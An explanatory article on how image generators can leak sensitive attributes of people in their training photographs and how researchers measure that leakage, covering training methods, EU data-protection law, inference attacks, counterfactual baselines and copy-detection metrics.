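# How generative image models leak sensitive attributes of people in their training images, and how the leakage is measured

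## What does it mean for an image generator to leak facts about a person?

An image generator is a computer model that produces new pictures, usually from a written description (a prompt) and sometimes from random numbers alone. Stable Diffusion, OpenAI's DALL·E and Google's Imagen are well-known examples. Developers train these models on very large collections of pictures, often with captions, and many of the pictures are photographs of real people. The people in these photographs are the generator's training subjects.

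An image generator leaks when someone can use it to learn something about a person in its training images that they could not have guessed without that person's photographs. The leak may be a whole photograph or a single fact, such as an illness. Developers rarely intend leaks and may not notice them.

Suppose a skin clinic has photographs of 5,000 patients' faces, which its doctors took for treatment records. The clinic trains a face generator on them so that it can give medical students made-up faces with realistic skin conditions and keep the real photographs private. It hopes that no face the generator produces will match a real person's.

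### How generators learn from photographs, and why they can retain them

Generative adversarial networks, the leading design until diffusion models overtook them, consist of two neural networks trained against each other. The generating network turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives both real photographs and generated pictures, and scores how likely each one is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to score more accurately and the generating network to produce pictures that score higher, until the two kinds of picture are hard to tell apart. The generating network can reproduce a training photograph without ever receiving one as input, because a discriminator that has come to recognise individual training photographs gives high scores to pictures that resemble them.

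Diffusion models learn by repairing damaged pictures. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, a survey of the risks of these models, describe a forward and a reverse process. The forward process takes a training photograph and adds random noise in small steps until nothing of the photograph is left. The reverse process uses a neural network to undo this. In the usual form of training, the network predicts the noise in a damaged picture, and the training procedure penalises the squared error:

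$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the photograph after $t$ steps, $\epsilon$ is the noise in it, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of that noise, and $c$ is the caption, which a separate text model turns into numbers. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the user's prompt in place of the caption.

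For any finite set of photographs, the function that minimises $L$ can be worked out, and a model that used it would memorise the set, turning noise back into training photographs and producing nothing else. Real diffusion models make new pictures because they don't reach that minimum. The same weights have to serve every photograph in the collection, which favours general patterns over particular ones. But a model can still closely fit a photograph that occurs many times in the data or looks like no other.

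Image autoregressive models treat pictures roughly as chatbots treat text. An encoder converts each picture into a sequence of tokens, which are codes from a fixed list, and the model learns to predict every token from the ones before it and from the caption:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, c)$$

Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of the training photographs. When a sequence of opening tokens occurs in only one photograph, the surest way to raise the probability of the tokens that follow is to memorize them.

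Image generators store a large set of numbers, called weights, rather than the training pictures themselves. A photograph can leave a trace in the weights that no one would recognise by looking at them. Wei and colleagues identify the main privacy weakness of diffusion models as their tendency to memorise details of training samples and reproduce them later. Captions that contain names or diagnoses increase the risk, because the model learns to connect a face with words that anyone can type into a prompt.

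### Which facts are sensitive, and what European law protects

A sensitive attribute is a fact about a person that others can see in an image or infer from it, and that can harm the person if disclosed. Examples include ethnicity, age, illness, disability, religious dress, scars and tattoos. Anyone can see that a person uses a wheelchair, but it may take a dermatologist to suspect lupus from a rash across the nose and cheeks. Scars and tattoos can also identify someone whose face is out of view, because they are often unique.

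The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to a narrower list. With limited exceptions, Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, health data, data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. The list therefore includes ethnicity, illness and disability, as well as religious dress when it reveals a belief, but not age. A scar or tattoo is covered only if it reveals protected information, such as an operation or a political allegiance. An ordinary portrait becomes biometric data in this sense only when someone processes it with technical means that can single out the person.

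Whether the GDPR applies to a finished image generator depends on whether the model counts as anonymous. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the national data protection authorities sit, sets out the test. The opinion notes that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer didn't design the model to reveal them. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about training subjects directly from it and the likelihood of someone obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Both estimates must take into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else.

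The Board requires this "for any data subject", so a generator that protects 4,999 of the clinic's patients and reproduces the remaining one would fail. The Board sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant" and leaves national authorities to judge it case by case. It lists attacks that a developer might test, including attribute inference, membership inference and the regurgitation of training data, but warns that a model that withstands them has shown resistance only to those attacks. Some models fail from the outset because their purpose is to reproduce a person. The Board's example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic it, and a generator fine-tuned on one person's portraits would seem to fail for the same reason.

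The opinion leaves Article 9 out of its analysis but cites the EU Court of Justice's interpretation of it. If an organisation collects sensitive and other data in bulk and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains at least one sensitive item and no exception applies. This rule is hard to comply with for a developer who copies millions of images of faces from the web.

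Several parts of this framework were under revision in 2026. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) were open for comment from 8 July to 30 October. Chatzitheodorou, in *It's all 'relative'*, describes the draft's approach as specific to the recipient, so the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. If the same approach applies to generators, the clinic's model could be anonymous for a school that has no patient photographs but personal data for the clinic itself. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, advise developers to consider synthetic data instead of personal data before they collect anything, but this helps only if the generator that produces the synthetic data does not leak.

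The EU was also negotiating the definition of personal data. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that on 21 October 2026 the member states' governments had settled their position on a bill to simplify the EU's data rules. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that they had agreed to keep the GDPR's existing definition. Negotiations between the EU institutions were still ahead.

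### Four levels of leakage

The most complete leak is a whole image. Suppose a student asks the clinic's generator for a woman in her fifties with rosacea and gets an almost pixel-for-pixel copy of a photo that a doctor took of one patient last March. The copy reveals everything visible in the photo, including details the student didn't ask for, such as the patient's face, the cross on her necklace and the consulting room behind her. Researchers use the term extraction for recovering such a near-copy. In partial memorisation, a milder form of leakage, the generator reproduces only some features, such as the necklace and the room around a different face.

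A generator can also leak an identity without copying any picture. It may change a patient's pose, lighting and hair but produce a recognisable face, one more similar to hers than different people's faces usually are to each other. A colleague who sees the image may conclude that she attended the clinic, which is a fact about her health even if the image shows no skin condition. Someone who has her photograph can also learn this without seeing a generated face, by showing that the photograph was in the training data. This is called membership inference.

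At the level of a single attribute, an attacker who already knows something about a person tries to learn more. Suppose a neighbour has the patient's name, or a holiday photo of her wearing a scarf, and uses the generator to find out whether she has a scar on her neck. This can succeed even if the generator never reproduces a training image. Luck is also hardest to rule out at this level. Many of a skin clinic's patients have eczema, so "eczema" may be the right answer for her even if the model has retained nothing about her.

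The last level is property inference, which means learning a fact about the training set as a whole. A few thousand generated faces may together show that a third of the clinic's patients have the rash of a sexually transmitted disease, or that nearly all of them belong to one ethnic minority. This exposes no individual, and the EDPB's test, which is about identifiable people, does not appear to apply. But the clinic may have had good reason to keep the figure private, and publishing it may harm the minority.

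A leak at one of these levels need not include the levels below it. A near-copy of a stranger's photograph shows a face and a disease but no name, and the harm begins when someone recognizes the face or runs it through a face search engine. A correct answer about a single scar can harm a person even if nobody ever recovers their photograph.

Four other problems sound much the same and are separate subjects:

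- Lepipas, Charalambides and colleagues, in *Leaky Diffusion*, showed in 2025 that prompts, and even the pictures made from them, can reveal who wrote the prompt or carry signs of the writer's dementia, which exposes the user and not a training subject.
- Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *PrivMark*, studied chat models that state the age, gender, race, eye colour or weight of a person in an uploaded photograph, where the information comes from the upload.
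- Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2023), in *Image Classifiers Leak Sensitive Attributes About Their Classes*, inferred the hair colour, gender and racial appearance of people whom a face recognition model had learned to identify, so the leaking model was a classifier and produced no pictures.
- Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reported in September 2026 that software agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites, which was a spill of stored files and involved nothing that a model had memorised.

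### What a tester has to work with

How much leakage a test can find depends on the tester's access. A tester who has only samples gets a fixed set of generated pictures, such as 10,000 invented faces that the clinic puts online, and can do little more than compare them with photographs from elsewhere. A tester who can prompt the model can choose the descriptions and repeat a promising one thousands of times. Some services also let the tester upload a picture for the model to complete. A tester who has the model's weights can give it any photograph and measure how well it predicts that photograph, which can't be measured from the generated pictures alone.

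Wei and colleagues divide attackers somewhat differently. Their black-box attacker sees only finished pictures, a category that covers both samples and prompting. A grey-box attacker also sees the network's intermediate output at every denoising step, but not the parameters, and a white-box attacker has unrestricted access. They call the black-box setting the most difficult and the most realistic. But white-box access is just as realistic when developers publish a generator's weights, since anyone can download them.

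The distinction also matters legally. The EDPB says any assessment of a model's anonymity should consider direct access to the model, and that a public model may need tougher testing than one only employees can reach. A filter that blocks near-copies of training images lowers the risk from queries, but it may do nothing against someone who has the weights and can run the model without the filter. Developers who audit their own generator can also compare every output with the training photographs, which can reveal retained material that an outsider might be unable to find.

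To judge whether two pictures show the same person, researchers use face embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often 512 of them, that a neural network computes from a face. Developers train this network on many photographs per person, so that pictures of one person lie close together and pictures of different people lie far apart. The usual measure of closeness between two lists $a$ and $b$ is their cosine similarity:

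$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The similarity score equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and is near 0 when they have nothing in common. It is not a probability, so a tester first has to measure how high different people normally score with each other, then set a threshold above that. If photographs of two different patients almost never exceed 0.4, and a generated face reaches 0.7 with one patient's photograph, the match is suspicious but not proof, because a search through millions of pairs will turn up some chance resemblances.

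The standard measure of picture quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones as sets. Inception is a neural network for recognising everyday objects. Researchers run both sets through it, record 2,048 numbers per image, and compare the averages $\mu$ and the covariances $\Sigma$ (how the numbers vary together) of the real images, $r$, and the generated ones, $g$:

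$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better, and zero means that the two sets match on these statistics. Pictures score well on FID if they are realistic and vary as much as the real ones do. FID cannot detect copying, because a generator that only output its training photographs would score almost perfectly against them. It also changes little if a model leaves out a single patient with a rare condition, since one face in 5,000 has little effect on an average.

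Many experiments on faces use CelebA, a public collection of about 200,000 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, such as whether the person wears eyeglasses or has blond hair. These labels make it easy to check an inferred attribute, but they don't include diagnoses or ethnicity. Struppek and colleagues used another classifier to label racial appearance, so their reference labels for that attribute are a model's estimates. They also found that labels often differ between photographs of the same person, because people take off their glasses and dye their hair, and they removed the inconsistent pictures before testing.

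CelebA's subjects differ from the clinic's patients in two ways that affect leakage. CelebA has about twenty photographs of each celebrity on average, while a clinic may hold only one of a patient, and a generator has more chances to retain a face that appears repeatedly in its training data. Photographs of the celebrities are also widely available online, so an attacker can look up their hair colour without using a generator.

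## When is a revealed attribute leaked rather than guessed?

In September 2025 an Instagram user in India uploaded a photograph of herself to Google's Gemini app and asked its image editor, Nano Banana, to show her in a saree. The edited picture showed a mole on her left hand. She said that she does have a mole there, but that the photograph, in which she wore a full-sleeved suit, did not show it. Her video about the mole had nearly seven million views by 16 September, when NDTV covered it in *Gemini Nano Banana AI Saree Trend Turns 'Creepy'* (2025) and noted that it could not verify her claims.

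Google answered two days later. Kanchwala (2025), in *Google Responds To Nano Banana AI Privacy Scare*, quoted a spokesperson who said that Google had not trained the model on user data from Google Photos, Workspace or Cloud. The spokesperson called it "a coincidence" when an attribute appears in the output but in none of the pictures in the same conversation.

### Four explanations for one mole

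Google's explanation is possible because real skin has moles, so generators add them to make skin realistic, even without any information about the person. Some will, by chance, appear where the person has a mole.

Many commenters thought that Gemini had used her other photographs. Google says in its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* that it trains no generative model outside Google Photos on personal data stored there. But an app can also use a stored photograph without training on it, by fetching it when it makes a picture, and Gemini has since gained this ability. Android Authority (2026) reported in April 2026 that paying subscribers in the US could let Gemini use labelled pictures of themselves from Google Photos. Sharon (2026), in *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users*, announced on 29 June that all eligible US users could opt in for free. If Gemini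 makes a picture with a matching mole today for a user who has opted in, the mole could come from the user's own albums.

The mole could also come from the training data. Google's statement excludes three of its own services but does not mention images on the public web, where an Instagram user may have posted photos of her hands many times.

Finally, the upload may have shown the mole, or a faint trace of it. NDTV placed the mole on her left arm, while IBTimes UK quoted her as saying it was on her left hand, which a full sleeve might not cover. But *Google Gemini Saree Trend Spooks Woman With ‘Creepy’ Result* (Dole, 2025) reported that the clothes covered her hands as well.

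A controlled test could separate these explanations. The tester would submit the same photograph and prompt 100 times from a new account with no other pictures in it, count how often a mole appears at that spot, and repeat this with photographs of other women of similar age and skin tone in full sleeves. If the mole appears in two of every hundred pictures both for her and for the other women, chance is enough to explain it. If it appears in thirty of hers, the tester can paint over her hands and arms in the upload and try again. A drop to two would mean that the upload had contained the information. If the rate is high only when she uses her own account, her stored photographs are probably the source. If the rate stays high with both the new account and the painted-over upload, that would point to the training data. Confirming that would require retraining the model without her pictures,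 which only Google could do.

Nobody has published such a test, but a rough calculation shows why one match proves little. Google (2025) said on 12 September that people had made more than 500 million images with the tool. Suppose that one image in 100 shows an arm or hand that the upload had hidden, which makes 5 million images. Suppose also that the generator adds a noticeable mole to one in 50 of these, and that one in 20 of those moles is close enough to a real one for its owner to call it a match. The expected number of matches is then

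$$5{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{20} = 5{,}000.$$

All three fractions are assumptions, but even if their product is a hundred times too high, 50 people would have seen a generated mole that matched a real one missing from their uploaded photos. People whose pictures had no mole, or had one in the wrong place, had no reason to post. The commenters who told the person in NDTV's report that the same had happened to them, one of them with tattoos, were also people who had seen a match. Someone would probably have reported a match whether or not the tool leaks, so the report is weak evidence for either explanation.

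### The comparison that defines leakage

The last step of the mole test, training the model again without the person, gives a general definition. A generator leaks an attribute of a training subject to the extent that an attacker who uses it is right more often than the same attacker would be with a generator trained without her. For person $i$ in training set $S$,

$$\text{leakage}_i = \Pr[\text{correct} \mid M_S] - \Pr[\text{correct} \mid M_{S \setminus i}],$$

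where $M_S$ is the generator as trained and $M_{S \setminus i}$ is one trained the same way on everything except her pictures. The probabilities are needed because both training and generation involve random numbers. Two generators trained on identical photographs will differ somewhat, so a single changed answer is not evidence of leakage.

Comparing what the attacker could infer before and after the generator's release would overcount leaks. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a study of privacy guarantees for the US census, explains that this comparison treats everything anyone learns from a release as a privacy violation, including general knowledge such as the fact that smoking causes cancer. The skin clinic's generator may teach a student that rosacea reddens the cheeks and nose, and the student may then recognise it in a patient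 on the bus. The counterfactual definition does not count this as a leak of the patient's condition, because the student would have learned the same from the clinic's other patients.

The definition does count a pattern as leakage about a person when she is its only source. If only one patient in the training images has a rare blistering disease, the generator learns the disease's appearance entirely from her photographs and could not reproduce it without them.

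A clinic with 5,000 patients would need to train 5,000 extra generators to apply the definition to each of them, and more to average out the randomness. Instead of training these, testers usually use held-out people, whose photographs could have been in the training set but were not. They run the same attack on both groups and use the success rate on the held-out people as the baseline.

The two groups must differ only in whether their photographs were used in training. The best way to ensure this is to choose the held-out patients at random before training. If the clinic trained on older photographs and held out those from a new camera, a difference in colour between the cameras could be mistaken for leakage. The clinic must also divide its data by patient rather than by photograph, or the held-out group will include people whose other photographs were used in training.

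Comparison with held-out people gives only an average leakage for the group. A tester who has the resources to train two generators can estimate leakage for individual patients by splitting the patients randomly in half and training one generator on each half, so that every patient is in the training data of only one generator. Repeating this with new random splits gives each patient a rough leakage score.

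### From a success rate to an amount of leakage

Suppose an attacker uses the clinic's generator to infer whether people have a scar on the neck, and is right for 75% of training subjects and 62% of matched outsiders. The leakage is the difference, 13 percentage points. Reporting only the 75% would greatly exaggerate it, because most of those answers would have been right even if the subjects' images had not been used in training.

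It can also help to ask how much of the remaining uncertainty the leak removed. Guessing already gave the right answer for 62% of people, which left 38% to learn:

$$\frac{0.75 - 0.62}{1 - 0.62} \approx 0.34$$

This excess could mean that the generator fully reveals the attribute of 34% of the training subjects and the attacker guesses the rest at the baseline rate. The same figures would also result if the generator made every subject's attribute slightly easier to guess without fully revealing any. The attacker can't necessarily tell which answers are leaks either. Of the 750 correct answers for 1,000 training subjects, about 620 would have been correct without the subjects' photographs.

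The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of people tested. The 95% confidence interval for the 13-point difference is about 9 to 17 points with 1,000 people in each group, but widens to between just above zero and about 26 points with 100 in each. The excess formula magnifies sampling error when the baseline is high. A rise from 95% to 97% gives an excess of 0.40, which looks worse than the scar example, though the two-point difference could easily be noise.

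Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, use an estimator of the same form for partial memorisation:

$$\lambda = \frac{P_{\text{sampler}} - P_{\text{fair}}}{1 - P_{\text{fair}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{sampler}}$ is how often a piece of the model's output also occurs in the training data, and $P_{\text{fair}}$ is how often this would happen if the model drew fairly from all valid possibilities. The experiments mainly used models trained on strings of symbols that followed an artificial grammar, which made it possible to count every valid piece and calculate $P_{\text{fair}}$ exactly. A test on photographs has to estimate its baseline from held-out people, because nobody can list every possible human face.

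The estimator counts any overproduction of training material as copying, even when it has another cause, as Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues point out. The excess formula has the same weakness. If the clinic's training subjects happened to have more visible scars than its outsiders, the formula would count that difference as leakage.

### Why an average can hide the people most at risk

Most attacks produce a score for each person rather than a yes or no. In the scar test, a higher score means the person is more likely to have a scar, and the tester flags everyone who scores above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of people with a scar whom the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of people without one whom it flags. In a membership test, the true positive rate is the share of training subjects flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of held-out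 people flagged.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting one rate against the other at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under that curve, the AUC, summarizes the test. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the attribute scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

The AUC gives every part of the curve equal weight, which is a poor fit for privacy. Imagine that a generator reproduces the faces of 10 training subjects out of 1,000 so clearly that a membership test gives them higher scores than any outsider, while it reveals nothing about the other 990. The AUC is then

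$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.505.$$

An attacker could identify ten patients with certainty, even though anyone who read only the AUC would conclude that the generator is safe. Another generator could have the same AUC because it slightly raises the score of everyone in its training set, and no attacker could identify anyone with confidence. The true positive rate at a very low false positive rate distinguishes the two. With a threshold that flags no outsiders, it is 1% for the first generator and close to zero for the second.

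False positives matter most when an attribute is rare. Suppose that 50 of the clinic's 5,000 patients have a certain disease, and that a test flags half of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. It flags 25 patients correctly and about 50 wrongly, so one in three flagged patients has the disease. If the false positive rate were 0.1%, the test would flag about 5 patients wrongly, and five in six flagged patients would have the disease. The share of flagged patients who have the disease is called the positive predictive value, or precision, and it is what matters to the patient and to an attacker about to act on an answer.

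### Is attribute inference only good guessing?

Statisticians fill gaps in surveys by predicting the missing answers from the ones people did give. This is called imputation. An attacker with a few thousand comparable records can predict a stranger's sensitive attributes in the same way, without using the model under attack. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested whether published attacks achieve more than imputation does. Their models were classifiers trained on tables, so the results apply to image generators only by analogy, but any claim of attribute leakage should include this comparison.

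"Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?" introduced two data sets. Texas-100X contains 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals, and Census19 contains 1,676,013 records from the 2019 US census survey. The study trained small neural networks on 50,000 records from each. The Texas networks predicted a patient's surgical procedure, and the census networks predicted whether a person earned more than $90,000 a year. The attacker knew every attribute in a record except one.

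The accuracy of the earlier attacks was already a reason to doubt them, because they were only slightly more accurate than imputation, which does not query the model. About 72% of the Texas patients are not Hispanic, so an attacker who always answers "not Hispanic" is right 72% of the time. Imputation was also right 72% of the time, and the best attack that queried the model was right 74% of the time. For race in the census data, always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time, imputation 82%, and the best attack 83%. Two attacks that ignored how common each race is were right only 6% of the time.

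Jayaraman and Evans then set a harder and more realistic task. From 10,000 training records, the attacker had to pick the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic or, in the census data, the 100 most likely to be Asian. Picking at random would give a precision of 28% for Hispanic people and about 6% for Asian people. They also varied how many comparable records the attacker could learn from.

The black-box attacker submitted the record with the sensitive value filled in and recorded the model's confidence in the correct prediction. The white-box attacker, who had the model's weights, found the ten neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with the attribute and measured their output for each candidate. The table gives the precision of imputation alone and of imputation combined with each attack.

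| Precision among the 100 people picked | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic patients: imputation alone | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Hispanic patients: with black-box access | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Hispanic patients: with white-box access | 64% | 51% | 50% |
| Asian census respondents: imputation alone | 91% | 25% | 55% |
| Asian census respondents: with black-box access | 89% | 27% | 60% |
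| Asian census respondents: with white-box access | 87% | 85% | 73% |

Access to the model gave almost no advantage to attackers who had 5,000 records of their own. White-box access helped those who had little data, because the weights contained statistical patterns that they lacked. The size of that advantage is less certain than it appears in the table, because the attack was partly compared with a badly trained imputation model. Imputation did worse with 500 census records than with 50, and it did worse than random guessing with 50 Texas records.

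None of this shows that the models leaked facts about particular people in their training data. To test for that, Jayaraman and Evans looked for records that imputation classed as non-Hispanic but that the white-box attack flagged as Hispanic with high confidence. The attack flagged about 76 such records per run and was right about 39 of them, a precision of 51%. They then deleted those 39 records and retrained the model. The new model, trained without their records, still exposed about 23 of the 39 people and newly exposed about 11 others. So for most of the 39, their own records had not caused the exposure. Randomness in retraining may also explain why the other 16 were no longer exposed, since retraining exposed 11 new people.

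Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change a trained model, did not help either. With a strict setting (an epsilon of 1), the white-box attack on its own still had a precision of 49% for Hispanic patients, the same as without differential privacy. This is expected if the attack relies on patterns that thousands of records share, since differential privacy limits each record's influence separately.

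The study shows that an attack can look impressive and expose people to real inferences without revealing anything that came from their own records. It is not evidence that image generators don't leak. These classifiers learned from about a dozen facts per person and returned only a prediction, while a photograph contains enough detail to be unique and a generator can sometimes reproduce it.

### Is a correct guess a privacy harm?

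Many differential privacy researchers would say that the model did not violate those 23 patients' privacy. Ten of them made this argument in an open letter about the 2020 US census. In a working paper, Kenny and colleagues had predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and where they lived. The predictions were as accurate with census data protected by differential privacy as with the older 2010 data, and they concluded that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy.

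In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) replied that the paper had confused two kinds of learning. If medical research shows that smoking causes cancer, anyone who hears that a 40-year-old man smokes can infer that he has a higher risk of cancer. The research did not invade his privacy, and it may have been finished before he was born. They wrote that counting this inference as a violation would be "to define science to be a privacy attack". They added that such a prediction depends on the inputs rather than the person, because it changes if the person moves house or changes their name.

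Jayaraman and Evans take the opposing view, drawing on earlier work by the computer scientist Graham Cormode. If releasing a model lets a stranger infer someone's sensitive attribute more accurately, they count that as a privacy risk whether or not the person was in the training data. A person harmed by an inference has no reason to care whether the attribute was leaked or guessed. They accept that a release adds no risk when the underlying patterns are already public, but those patterns often aren't public. For example, the clinic's generator might reveal that a certain pattern of pale patches is common among patients from one village and usually hereditary. An employer could use that against villagers who have never been to the clinic.

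The disagreement is partly about what privacy is for. Bun and colleagues ask whether a person is worse off because her own record was used, which is the right question for someone deciding whether to take part in a census or let a clinic use her photograph. Jayaraman and Evans ask whether people are worse off because a model exists, which is what someone deciding whether to release it needs to know. The two harms need different remedies. Withholding a photograph can prevent leakage about the person in it, but it doesn't help the villagers if the generator learns the same pattern from their neighbours' photographs. Only limits on the model's release or output can help them.

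The two questions also need different baselines. Comparing people in the training images with similar people outside them, on the same generator, shows how much a person's own photographs added to the attacker's accuracy. Comparing an attacker who has the generator with one who has only comparable data shows how much the generator added for everyone. A developer who reports only the first comparison may miss a serious harm to a group. If only the second is reported, the developer may conclude that the generator memorised people when it learned a general pattern.

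### Removing a person's photographs exactly

Retraining a small classifier once without 39 records is easy, but retraining separately for every person in a large image collection would take far too much computing. Researchers have therefore mostly estimated the influence of training pictures instead of removing them. Zheng Dai and David Gifford, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found a way around this computing limit and published it in *Nature Communications* in August 2026 as *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*.

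*When AI art has no author*, an MIT press release on WebWire, describes the researchers' "diffusion ensemble", a set of small diffusion models that make a picture together. Each model trains on a different part of the data. To find out what the ensemble would have produced without a particular photograph, the researchers switch off the models that trained on it. The remaining models never used the photograph, so they are exactly the ensemble that would have existed without it. The researchers can remove all the pictures by one artist, or all the photographs of one person, in the same way.

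The method would be of little use if such ensembles made bad pictures, but Dai and Gifford found their pictures about as good, by standard measures, as those from 24 ordinary diffusion models trained on the same data. The ensembles did poorly on small data sets but improved faster than the ordinary models as the data grew.

They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections, including CelebA. For each generated picture they produced the alternatives that would have resulted from removing each piece of training data in turn. One example that Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, reproduces comes from a model trained on works by 744 artists, shown beside the versions that leaving out each artist would have given. The distance between the original and the most different alternative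 is the picture's "counterfactual radius":

$$r(x) = \max_i \, d\left(x, x_{-i}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the generated picture, $x_{-i}$ is the version made without piece $i$ of the training data, and $d$ measures how different two pictures are. A radius near zero means no single piece changed the picture much.

The radius shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay. With the largest sets, they could often remove any one image, or every photograph of a given person, without changing the generated picture. The trend held for differences in pixels and in meaning, for models with text prompts, and when they removed a fixed fraction of the data instead of a single piece. To check whether the ensemble design had caused the effect, they also trained 1,282 separate models from scratch and found the same effect. According to the trade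 blog Kaptur, those models used small subsets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so this check did not cover faces or large training sets.

People who suspect that a generator has copied a photograph usually look for the training picture most like the output. Kaptur reports that, in models trained on tens of thousands of images, this picture was almost never the one whose removal from the training set changed the output most. A generated face can therefore resemble a training subject even though it would have looked the same without her picture in the set. By the counterfactual definition, such a face leaks nothing about her.

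The finding is weaker evidence that large generators are safe. It holds only "often", and a few exact copies among thousands of harmless pictures would barely affect the trend. An attacker can search for those exceptions, for example by prompting with a patient's name. A single neural network may also retain individual photographs more readily than an ensemble in which each photograph is used to train only some of the components.

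Removing one piece of data at a time can miss a leak when the data contain the same information twice. If the clinic has filed a patient's photograph under two different numbers, deleting either copy may change nothing, because the model can still learn her face from the other. Deleting every photograph of her solves this only if someone has found them all, including those in which she is in the background. Dai told Yavuz that a generator might still produce something like a famous painting after the original was removed, if traces of it remained elsewhere in the data.

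Distances between whole pictures are also a crude way to detect a sensitive attribute. A mole takes up a tiny part of a portrait. If removing a woman's photographs from the training set made the mole disappear, the two portraits would still be nearly identical by most measures, and the radius would be close to zero. To test for that kind of leak, a researcher would have to check for the mole in many pictures from models trained with and without her photographs.

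## Can a person's photograph be recovered from a model, or shown to have been used?

Most leakage tests on image generators concern whole photographs rather than single features such as a mole. In an extraction test, the tester tries to recover a near-copy of a training photograph from the model. In a membership test, the tester already has a photograph and tries to establish whether the developer trained the model on it.

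Recovering a photograph and showing that it was used for training can both expose sensitive attributes. A near-copy from the skin clinic's generator would show a patient's face together with her rash and scars. Proof that a photograph was used reveals whatever all the training subjects have in common. If the clinic had trained its generator only on people with psoriasis, anyone who could show that a patient's photograph was in the training set would know her diagnosis, even if the photograph showed clear skin.

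Membership in a collection gathered from the public web usually reveals much less, because it shows only that a picture was once online. But such collections can contain pictures that nobody meant to publish. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) point out that LAION, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion, includes several patients' medical images that were published unintentionally.

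### What counts as a copy

Even a generator that has memorised a photograph will usually get some pixel values slightly wrong, so a tester has to decide how close is close enough. The simplest measure is the typical difference between corresponding pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two pictures and $d$ is the number of values in each. When Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the name of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, it produced a picture at a distance of only 0.031 from a training photograph of her. The prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama" produced an entirely recognisable picture of Obama, but it did not count as a copy because its distance from every training image was above 0.3. Nasr and colleagues made the definition strict on purpose, and they accept that new pictures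 of recognisable people can also harm privacy.

Pixel distance can also be too lenient. Two portraits of different people against the same grey wall may differ in few pixels, which makes them look like copies. One remedy is to cut both pictures into 16 tiles and use the distance between the least similar pair of tiles. Another is to calibrate the distance against the picture's neighbours:

$$\ell(\hat{x}, x) = \frac{\ell_2(\hat{x}, x)}{\alpha \cdot \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{y \in N}\ell_2(\hat{x}, y)}$$

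In this formula, $\hat{x}$ is the generated picture, $x$ is the training picture it may have copied, and $N$ is the set of training pictures closest to $\hat{x}$, usually 50. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and a cut-off of 0.9, a generated picture counts as a copy only if its distance to $x$ is less than 45% of its average distance to the pictures in $N$. A plain grey portrait no longer counts as a copy, because it is about equally close to many training pictures. For the same reason, the test may miss a real copy of a photograph that has dozens of near-duplicates in the training set.

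Copy-detection embeddings work like face embeddings, except that their developers train the network to give similar lists of numbers to a picture and to cropped, recoloured or compressed versions of it. They can recognise a copy that the generator has shifted or brightened, which pixel distance would miss. Researchers again have to choose a cut-off, and they also have to choose the definition of copying it represents. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, counted a picture as a replica if it contained an object that also appeared in a training image, with only minor differences. Under that definition, a generated picture that reproduces the consulting room and necklace from a patient's photograph is a copy, even if it shows a different face.

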